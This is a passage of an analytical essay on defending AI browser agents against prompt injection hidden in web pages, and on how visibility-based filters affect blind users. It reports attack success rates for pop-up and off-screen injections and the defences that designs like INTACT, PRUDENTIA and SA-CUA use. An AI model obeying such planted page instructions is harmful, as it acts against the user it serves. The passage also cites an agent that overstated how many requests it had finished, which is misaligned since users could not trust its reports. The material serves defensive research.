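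The 86% figure overstates what an ordinary advertiser could have achieved, because the main test assumed that the attacker knew the user's request. When Zhang and colleagues had a model guess the request from the screen, the agents clicked about a third of the time. The models tested are also old. But whatever the exact rate, the study supports the view that a model can see exactly what a person sees and still be wrong about whom to obey.

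Some of the agents also received the pop-up's alt text. When the researchers left it empty, those agents' click rate fell by about 24 percentage points on desktop tasks and 19 on websites. Matching words in the picture and the accessibility tree therefore made these agents more likely to click. A program that compared the two to find hidden text would not have flagged the pop-up, so agreement between them shows only that the text isn't hidden.

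Newer models do better. Seip and colleagues ran ten of their harder tasks on Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 with Anthropic's safety classifiers on. Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks. Sonnet 5 fell for two, both e-mails from an address that closely resembled a colleague's. The agent mistook the sender, but nothing in the e-mails was hidden, so no rule about visibility could have helped.

### How can software enforce the difference?

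A developer can instruct a model to treat page text as information only, but the model may not comply. Iqbal quotes OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Several research groups have therefore enforced this rule with ordinary software around the model, which does not follow instructions in page text. Their designs combine three methods.

**Marks of origin.** INTACT's records let the surrounding software refuse any action that an element doesn't support. A paragraph can't be clicked, so a step that tries to click one fails whatever its text. In one of Iqbal's constructed examples, a payment company's form on a checkout page contains an off-screen field for the names of the items in the basket. A conventional planner filled it in, but INTACT's planner couldn't because the call used to decide about the field never received the names.

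Before the agent sees a page, *Prismata* (2026) labels its parts by origin, removes those that the task doesn't need, and makes others read-only by removing the identifiers that the agent would use to click them. Under such a scheme, the agent could still read the shop's off-screen paragraph but would have nothing in it to click. Google's agent in Chrome uses a coarser version. According to Iqbal, it hides embedded frames that come from sites unrelated to the task. Hiding frames doesn't help when an advertiser's script writes directly into the shop's page.

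How well this works depends on who supplies the marks. *Prismata* uses a language model to infer from cues in the markup who wrote each element. An earlier design, untrusted content masking, relies on the site's owner or a model to identify the regions outsiders can write to. Iqbal reports that a single wrong label raised the success rate of attacks on this design from 0% to 6%, close to the 8% for a defence that relied only on instructions to the model.

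**Text held in variables.** Another method keeps untrusted words away from the model that plans the agent's actions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built an agent called PRUDENTIA that replaces such text in the accessibility tree with a placeholder. On a forum page, the planner might receive something like this:

```
button "Upvote"     [trusted]
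text   VARIABLE_18  [untrusted]
```

The planner can press the button, pass the variable to another tool, or show its contents to the user, all without reading them. A second model, which cannot act, can answer questions about the text, and its answers also go into variables. If the planner needs to read the text itself, it can either ask the user to vouch for it or read it without permission and then get approval for every later action with consequences. For an e-mail with ten jobs to do, the user answers one question to vouch for the e-mail, or ten to approve each job.

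The planner directly sees only the trusted parts of the page, so a cautious system can hide a lot of harmless content from it. In PRUDENTIA's published example, even the forum's own heading "Comments" became a variable.

SA-CUA, the system built by Seip and colleagues, does the same with screenshots. It starts with the whole screenshot blacked out and uncovers only the parts it can establish as the site's own. A value from a covered part, such as a product name in a forum post, can reach the planner only after passing a check. The system uses sources the page can't influence, such as the user's request, to work out what the value should look like. An ordinary program then compares the value with that expectation, so persuasive wording can't help it pass.

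SA-CUA also uncovers text that fits a narrow pattern, such as a price or a date, because such text can't contain an instruction. However, a price can fit the pattern and still be wrong.

SA-CUA uses the accessibility tree to decide what to uncover, and it blacks out any part of the screen that has no matching object in the tree. The basket's service charge has no such object, so the planner would receive a black patch in its place. It would find out about the charge only if it queried the second model, which receives the full screen. This follows from the published design, but the researchers didn't test this case. It suggests that a system can be very good at stopping hostile instructions and still miss a charge on the page.

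**Confirmation.** The last method is to stop and ask the user before taking an action outside the task. Deivasigamani and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts opening the phone's settings while summarising a note. Nothing in the request calls for that step, so the software should ask the user first.

People who see too many consent requests start to approve them without reading, so a good system makes few. INTACT's requests for consent to third-party actions would interrupt 112 of the 1,091 tasks in ordinary use. But 58 of those interruptions were about cookie notices, and another 22 arose because a site kept some of its own content under a second domain name, as Sam's Club does. INTACT also doesn't require consent for the site's own buttons, and Iqbal leaves the job of recognising when pressing one amounts to a purchase to a separate layer. An agent for the shop basket would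 need that layer, because the "Pay now" button belongs to the shop.

### What do these designs cost?

| System and test | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, protected | Usefulness, unprotected | Usefulness, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTACT, plans for 1,091 real pages | 73.1% | 12.8%, all held for consent | 59.3% of plans judged suitable | 56.2% |
| PRUDENTIA, a forum and a code-hosting site | 14.6–61.1% | 0% | 25.0–72.9% of tasks completed | 50.0–85.4% |
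| SA-CUA, injected text within needed material | 38.5% | 0% | 98.5% of tasks completed | 81.5% |
| SA-CUA, ten simulated sites, no attacks | – | – | 91.9% of tasks completed | 49.5% |
| SA-CUA, desktop tasks, no attacks | – | – | 58.3% of tasks completed | 38.9% |

The PRUDENTIA row gives ranges because Kolluri and colleagues tested four models on each site. Those models, which include GPT-4o and o4-mini, are no longer current. The SA-CUA rows are for GPT-5.6-Luna.

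PRUDENTIA appears to make agents both safer and more useful, but the tasks favored it. The agent only had to post a comment or react to a post, which it could do without reading what anyone had written, so hiding the untrusted text removed a distraction without hiding anything the agent needed. On a different benchmark, which included tasks that depend on the contents of e-mails and files, PRUDENTIA with o3-mini completed 59.1% of tasks without asking the user anything. An agent that sought approval for every action with consequences completed 24.3% without asking.

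SA-CUA's results on the ten simulated sites are probably a better guide to shopping. On those sites, which included a shop, a bank and a travel service, the agent's success rate fell by almost half. Seip and colleagues explain that several tasks required the agent to act on information it couldn't independently verify, such as a request to find and buy a laptop that meets some condition when the seller's description is the only way to tell whether it does. Shopping consists largely of such requests.

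Part of the loss occurs because SA-CUA is too cautious about what it uncovers. On 160 hand-labelled screens, it let through none of the free text that outsiders could have written. With GPT-5.6-Luna proposing the rules, it also covered 56% of the trusted items on web pages. In the same test, untrusted content masking covered about 5% of the trusted items but let through 37% of that free text. A better labelling method could reduce this loss, but it wouldn't help with facts that exist only in the seller's description.

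INTACT lost little by its own measure, a language model's judgement of plans that nobody carried out. The model gave no clear verdict on roughly a third of the plans, and it rated INTACT's plans unsuitable about twice as often as the conventional planner's (10% against 4.9%). INTACT was also slow, with a median planning time of 83 seconds against the conventional planner's 2.5. Iqbal estimates that running calls in parallel would reduce INTACT's time to about 12.5 seconds. Each task costs less than half a cent.

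These results favour applying the strict controls only to the few actions in which a shopping agent spends money, sends personal data or agrees to terms. The agent can still use what a seller says about a kettle to choose between products, since a poor choice does limited harm. None of the three groups tested this arrangement on a shop, so it is unknown how much it would hinder the agent.

### When should an agent open a closed panel?

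A closed panel differs from other hidden text because anyone can read its contents by opening it, though nobody has received them yet. An agent should open one when the user's question depends on what is inside, or when the user is about to commit money on terms that the panel probably contains. On the basket page, an agent that has to report the returns policy needs to open the panel that contains it, but has no reason to open a panel of care instructions for the kettle.

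Even if the policy loaded with the page, opening the panel is better than copying the text from the HTML. A page may contain several versions of a policy, for different countries or types of customer, and show each visitor only one. Pressing the button also confirms that a customer can reach the text, so the agent doesn't mistake a leftover that the shop forgot to delete for a real policy.

Opening a panel is usually safe, but it isn't always the same kind of action. Iqbal's system classifies what an element can do by whether the effect is reversible, and the categories are useful here:

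- **A change within the page**, such as unfolding text that has already loaded. The agent can reverse it, so it needn't ask.
- **A request to a server**, such as fetching the policy on demand. The agent can't recall it once sent, though a request for a returns policy is normally harmless.
- **Submitting a form or moving to another page.** The label alone doesn't settle what will happen, so the agent should look more closely first.

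Vardanyan reports that agents working from tree snapshots sometimes can't identify which control opens a hidden menu or date picker. A screenshot may show an arrow or heading that makes the right control obvious. After pressing it, the agent should check that the panel's state has changed to "expanded" and read the page again, because the earlier copy won't contain the new text.

The agent should then tell its user what it relied on, at least for anything that affects the decision. For the basket, it could report that the total is £42, including a £4 service charge that appears on screen but not in the screen-reader text, and that it found the returns terms in a panel it opened. It needn't explain that it learned the bin's purpose from a label. If it used a fact from the off-screen paragraph, such as free delivery to the user's postcode, it should say where the fact came from and look for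 the same promise somewhere the user can check. If the panel wouldn't open, it should say that it couldn't confirm the returns policy, even if it found a likely version in the HTML.

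## Would such a rule help or harm disabled people?

An agent's account of what it relied on is useful only if the user can check it, and blind and sighted users can check different parts of a page. A visibility rule designed around one group can therefore fail the other. It could remove words that a blind person's agent needs, or lead site owners to change the text that screen readers announce. Defences meant for machines have also long shut out disabled people.

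### How well do agents work for blind people?

In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four blind or low-vision people a browser agent for a week and recorded 638 requests, including shopping, booking travel and editing documents. In a follow-up comparison, the participants completed 40% of tasks with the agent, at about 42 seconds each, and 25% with only a screen reader, at about 217 seconds each. Four people are too few to establish how large the benefit is in general, but it's easy to see why these participants wanted an agent.

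They had much more trouble knowing what the agent had done. It reported finishing 484 requests but had correctly finished only 189 of them, or 39%. It had failed at another 113. The remaining 182 requests had left something open, and the agent hadn't asked about it. When someone wanted the cheapest sparkling water, for example, it picked one of several flavours at the same price. Interviews showed that participants had been unaware of the other options in 95% of such situations.

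Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that pauses when a request leaves a choice open. Ten blind or low-vision people tried it on nine tasks and completed 5.5 on average, compared with 3.9 using OpenAI's Operator. Morae took about 129 seconds, compared with 87 for Operator, mainly because people were making choices that Operator had made for them. Operator also ran in a remote browser, which it showed as a stream of pictures. Screen readers couldn't inspect that browser, so participants had to take Operator's results largely on trust.

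In *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026), Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues recorded eight sighted and eight blind or low-vision people doing 60 everyday tasks on Windows laptops. They then gave the same tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.5 under three conditions.

| Who did the tasks | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people | 99% | 92 seconds |
| Blind and low-vision people | 85% | 211 seconds |
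| Claude, with mouse and keyboard | 78% | 325 seconds |
| Claude, with keyboard only | 42% | 651 seconds |
| Claude, with the screen magnified to 150% | 28% | 1,072 seconds |

Claude still saw the whole screen in the keyboard-only condition, so that row shows the effect of losing the mouse, not sight. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues call such agents inherently "sighted". A sighted user can watch the pointer move and take over when it goes wrong, whereas a blind user gets very little feedback. When the blind participants worked alone, they checked carefully by waiting for the screen reader to finish, repeating actions to confirm them, and looking for messages such as "Saved" or "Added to cart". Claude often completed every step except the final confirming one.

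In the longest study, *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people used an agent with desktop programs for three weeks and gave it 1,258 commands. GPT-5 completed 52.5% of them and partly completed another 34%. It wrongly told one user that Word had no option for custom margins. A sighted user could open the menu and see the option, but a blind user would have to search for it item by item. Some participants never gave the agent banking tasks or passwords, so the success rate covers only what they were willing to delegate. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important."

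The better models that have replaced the ones in these studies would presumably fail less often, but they don't fix a blind user's difficulty in checking the result, which comes mostly from how the agent presents its work. *More Than Just Access* (2026), on how blind and low-vision people use generative AI, points out that most research on trust in AI assumes that users can inspect the output visually. It cites evidence that blind and low-vision people prefer to question a system back and forth, and that they still take high-stakes tasks to a person they trust.

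### What would a filter take away?

None of these researchers removed hidden text from pages to test how well blind people's agents worked without it, so the harm from such a filter is an inference. The inference is strong for the names of controls. If a filter removed the bin button's aria-label, the user's screen reader would still announce "Remove item", so the agent would have less information about the button than the user.

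Descriptions and status messages matter too. Without a password field's description, an agent has to guess the password rules, and if it can't read the message "Item removed", it may press the button again. Kodandaram and colleagues saw a similar mistake in Excel, where an agent didn't recognise that it had already created a sheet and kept creating more.

A filter can avoid this. The agent in the *Morae* field study removed invisible elements from the page but kept any control it could identify by aria-label, role or name. Such a filter keeps the bin button but could still drop the word "Was", which doesn't belong to a control.

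Detectors that block a whole page can do more damage than a filter that drops a label. BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 6.9% of clean pages in the experiment described earlier, or 69 pages in 1,000. Suppose each blocked page leaves the user with one task to finish by hand, with the times and success rates in the table above. At the same error rate, a sighted user would need about 1.8 hours and finish nearly all the tasks, while a blind user would need about four hours and fail at around 11 of them.

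### Will site owners fill ARIA with advertising?

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas in October 2025, it advised site owners to add descriptive ARIA roles, labels and states. Within days, accessibility specialist Adrian Roselli objected in *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO*, predicting that marketers would fill any ARIA attribute that accepts human words with search terms, as they had long done with alt text. Roselli had already seen keywords stuffed into aria-label and thought OpenAI was now inviting more of it.

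The people who approve a shop's pages would hardly notice such stuffing. Suppose a page lists 40 kettles and the shop adds 12 promotional words to the label of each link. A sighted customer would see no change, but a blind customer who goes through the whole list would hear another 480 words, which takes two minutes at 240 words a minute.

Steve Faulkner criticised the same advice for a different reason. HTML already has elements for buttons, links and form fields, and browsers give them the right roles without ARIA. In HTML5 Accessibility's *ChatGPT sez Build with semantics first*, Faulkner looked for guidance from OpenAI on using ordinary HTML to support Atlas and found none, then asked ChatGPT how to code for Atlas and considered its answer much better than OpenAI's advice. The W3C's first rule of ARIA is likewise to use a native HTML element wherever one does the job.

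If a shop writes "Pay now" inside a native button, sighted customers, blind customers and agents all get the same two words, so stuffing the button with keywords would make it worse for everyone. Building the button from a generic element and naming it with aria-label creates a second piece of text that most of the shop's customers and staff will never see. Advice to "add ARIA" therefore tends to produce more of the text that is easiest to abuse or neglect.

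The reply to both critics is that agents give businesses a reason to fix pages they unfairly left broken for disabled customers. Search Engine Journal reports that Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, classed 57.2% of requests for web pages as automated in one week around the start of June 2026. Many came from scrapers, which shops don't want to help. But a shop whose "Buy" button has no name may lose sales that an agent would have made, and naming the button helps blind customers too. A participant in Peng and colleagues' study likewise said that an interface accessible to screen reader users is probably easier for AI as well.

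That reply is right about names and roles, but it doesn't cover everything disabled people need. Low contrast is the most common failure on popular home pages, and fixing it doesn't help an agent that reads the accessibility tree. An agent that works from screenshots gives a shop little reason to add accessible names to its buttons. A shop can also serve agents through a separate channel, such as the site tools that ChatGPT's desktop app can use, without fixing its broken page.

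### Is the markup getting better or worse?

The figures so far support neither side. The February 2026 WebAIM survey, which came four months after OpenAI's advice, shows a large rise in ARIA. But Search Engine Journal notes that pages also grew by 22.5%, to an average of 1,437 elements. There were about nine ARIA attributes per hundred elements in both years, so most of the rise is what we would expect from bigger pages. WebAIM blames the growing complexity on third-party code libraries and AI-assisted programming.

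There is little sign that businesses are fixing their sites to attract agents either. A shop that wanted to do this would start with its unnamed buttons and unlabelled form fields, and both faults became slightly more common between the two surveys. Missing alt text became less common. However, the surveys looked at home pages, and a shop might well repair its checkout first.

The survey can't count stuffed labels because its software mostly checks whether a label exists. Better evidence would come from tracking how long aria-labels are and how many contain words that don't appear near the control on screen. Until then, Roselli's prediction is based on a few sightings and the history of alt text, though that history is a good reason to take it seriously.

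Whether the rule helps or harms disabled people will depend partly on how agents are designed. If an agent uses a control's label only to find out what the control does, and takes facts about a kettle from text that customers can check, the shop gains nothing by stuffing the label with extra text.

### When defences against machines catch disabled people

A CAPTCHA is a test that a website uses to tell people from software, such as typing the distorted letters in a picture. W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021) explains why it conflicts with assistive technology. A screen reader needs text, but if the site supplied the letters as text, other software could read them too. WCAG therefore exempts the test from its usual alt text rule if the site states the test's purpose and offers a version that uses another sense.

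The usual alternative is a recording of spoken characters, which the site also has to distort. In one test, none of the four participants could solve an early Hotmail version, though all had good hearing. Deaf-blind people can use neither the visual nor the audio test. Researchers at the University of Maryland beat Google's audio test 90% of the time using Google's own speech recognition. The test had become easier for machines than for many of the people it was supposed to admit. W3C says such tests fail to "properly recognize users with disabilities as human".

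With its later "I'm not a robot" checkbox, Google judged visitors partly by their behaviour, including mouse movement and keyboard navigation. At first, people could complete it comfortably with assistive technology. W3C later reported that many keyboard users were getting an old-fashioned picture test instead, and that some who asked for the audio version were told their computer might be sending automated queries. Keyboard use may be only part of the explanation, because W3C's own checks on Google's test page mostly succeeded, and private browsing or blocked cookies could also trigger the harder test.

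Some sites instead set a trap by adding a form field hidden from people and rejecting any submission in which it is filled in, since simple robots fill in every field. If the site hides the field only by moving it off screen, a screen reader still announces it, and a blind customer who fills it in looks like a robot. W3C describes a trap on Hilton's sign-in page labeled "This field is for robots only. Please leave blank." The label lets a blind person avoid the trap. It is also an instruction about robots that any visitor, including an agent, ought to follow, but a crude injection detector might well flag it.

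Android's accessibility service lets apps such as screen readers and switch controls read the screen and press buttons in other apps, but malware can use the same powers. Help Net Security's *Google limits Android accessibility API to curb malware abuse* names one program that uses them to steal personal data before demanding a ransom, and another that gives attackers remote control of the phone.

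Google has tightened the rules in stages. In 2017 it told developers to justify using the service or face removal from its app store, then paused the ban to consider "responsible and innovative" uses (Android Police, 2017). In 2021 it began requiring declarations from developers. Google (2025) announced a further change for 28 January 2026 that concerns agents directly. Under this change, apps may not use the service to initiate, plan and execute actions autonomously, because they could change settings or get round privacy controls without the user's knowledge.

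Google's current policy, *Use of the AccessibilityService API*, exempts verified tools whose main purpose is to help disabled people. A general voice assistant doesn't qualify, even if it helps some people with motor impairments. So the policy lets an AI agent designed for blind people operate other apps through the API but doesn't let a mainstream assistant do the same, even though a blind person might rely on either.

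Android 17 goes further for people who turn on Advanced Protection, an optional security mode. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) says the mode removes access to the accessibility service from every app that isn't labelled as an accessibility tool. Screen readers keep their access, but testers in Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* could no longer grant it to an app that displays floating notifications.

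One important advantage of Google's exemption over a CAPTCHA is that the developer has to show what the app is for, and the user doesn't have to prove a disability. Its weakness is that accessibility tools are hard to distinguish from general ones when so many screen reader users already use general AI products for help with online tasks.

### Why might a screen reader user look like a bot?

Websites don't normally receive notice that a visitor is using a screen reader. The screen reader gets the page from the visitor's browser, and the site's scripts detect only the effects, such as key presses, changes of focus and clicks. An agent that works from a tree snapshot in an ordinary browser can produce much the same effects, because it too can press a button without moving a pointer across the page.

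In Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues' recordings, sighted people averaged 52 mouse actions per task. The blind participants in the comparison made no mouse actions and averaged 179 key presses, mostly to move from one element to the next. A site that treated the absence of mouse activity as evidence of automation would have flagged all of them. Speed wouldn't have helped identify the agent, since Claude performed about a third of an action per second and both groups of people about 0.8.

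If sites asked screen readers to identify themselves, every shop would learn that a customer was probably blind before the customer chose to mention it. W3C says people with disabilities are generally reluctant to disclose anything about their disability on the web unless they have their own reasons to. Disabled people and their organisations have usually strongly opposed others' proposals for a special register of people who can't pass CAPTCHAs, because of privacy and stigma. They don't object to every form of disclosure. Bookshare, a US library for people who can't read standard print, requires proof of disability, but its members apply knowingly.

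Anonymous tokens avoid some of this. With Privacy Pass, a visitor who passes one test receives cryptographic tokens that satisfy later checks without identifying them. But the visitor must still pass a CAPTCHA first, and the tokens don't resolve whether a site should admit an agent sent by a real person. If a blind customer uses an agent as assistive technology because they can't operate a badly built checkout, blocking the agent also keeps the customer out.

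A visibility rule should therefore work inside the agent. If it depended on websites sending one version of a page to agents and another to people, the sites would first have to tell agents from people, and they would make the same mistakes.

### Visible to which user?

Lan and Kaul's firewall follows the principle that an agent shouldn't reason about anything its user can't see. Taken literally, that principle makes no sense for a totally blind user. If "the user" means an average sighted person, the principle protects that person instead of the blind user. Here is what two customers could check for themselves if an agent reported on the shop's basket.

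| What the agent reports | A sighted customer | A blind customer with a screen reader |
|---|---|---|
| There is a £4 service charge | Can see it | Can't find it |
| An off-screen paragraph promises free delivery | Can't see it | Can hear it |
| The kettle used to cost more | Sees the old price struck out | Hears "Was" before the old price |
| The shop accepts returns | Can open the panel and read the terms | Can open the panel and hear the terms |

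Suppose the agent follows a rule based on sighted perception. It correctly tells the blind customer that the total is £42, including the charge. This helps, because the customer would not otherwise have heard about the charge. But the screen reader announces only £38 for the goods, so the customer can't tell whether the agent or the page is wrong. The agent also ignores the paragraph about delivery. If the customer hears that paragraph and asks about it, the agent may reply that the page contains no such promise.

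An agent that reads only the accessibility tree misses a charge that appears only on screen. Its report matches what a blind customer hears from a screen reader, so the customer can't catch the omission by comparing the two. The customer needs an agent that reads both versions of the page and can explain how they differ.

The same applies to attacks. A blind customer may hear an attacker's off-screen instruction and realise that something is wrong, but would miss one that is on screen and marked aria-hidden. Text hidden from the user is a reasonable warning sign, but which text is hidden depends on the user.

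An agent could ask its user which senses they rely on and adjust its rule. That would be better than assuming that everyone can see, but disabled users would have to disclose their disability to the company that runs the agent. The categories would also be too simple, since many screen reader users have some sight. An agent that records who could perceive each piece of text doesn't need to ask, because it can tell every user about any mismatch that affects the decision.

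### What would make a rule safe?

A safe rule would keep every name, description, state and status message that the browser gives a screen reader. It could mark them as unseen and prevent them from changing the agent's goals, but it shouldn't delete them. Developers can test this easily by comparing the accessibility tree of ordinary pages with what reaches the model and treating each missing name as a fault. When a detector flags a passage, the agent should withhold only that passage and tell the user, since withholding the whole page would harm a blind user much more.

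The rule also shouldn't require new markup that only agents read. People would never see or hear that markup, so they wouldn't notice when it went out of date, which is roughly what happened to longdesc. The markup would also give companies less commercial reason to fix the page itself. Separate tools and data files for agents can still be useful, but an agent should confirm anything important, such as a price, on the page that customers use.

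Disabled people need to test the rule before developers rely on it. The studies so far did not test a visibility rule, and each had between four and ten blind or low-vision participants. They also covered a narrow range of disabilities. Kodandaram and colleagues recruited only blind people who primarily use screen readers, and Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues left their one magnifier user out of the analysis of how participants worked. People who control a computer by voice or with a switch may have different problems, for instance when an agent refers to a button by a name that is hidden from a voice user who needs to say it.

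Automated benchmarks can do part of the testing. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026) gave agents 225 tasks in which they had to explain each step to someone who couldn't see the screen. In 43 of the tasks, the agent had to stop for approval before an important action, such as sending a payment. Gemini-3.5-Flash succeeded on 44% of all the tasks. The benchmark accepts only one route through each task, so some of the failures may have been reasonable alternatives. It also scores explanations against written criteria, which can't show whether a blind person would have understood them or noticed an error.

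A trial of the visibility rule could use pages with known faults, such as a charge missing from the accessibility tree or a label left over from an old icon. Blind, low-vision and sighted participants would shop on those pages with the agent. The researchers would record how often the agent got the total wrong and how often the participant noticed before paying. They should also let participants choose how often the agent stops to ask. One person in the *Morae* study was happy for the agent to proceed alone but expected other blind users to want more pauses.
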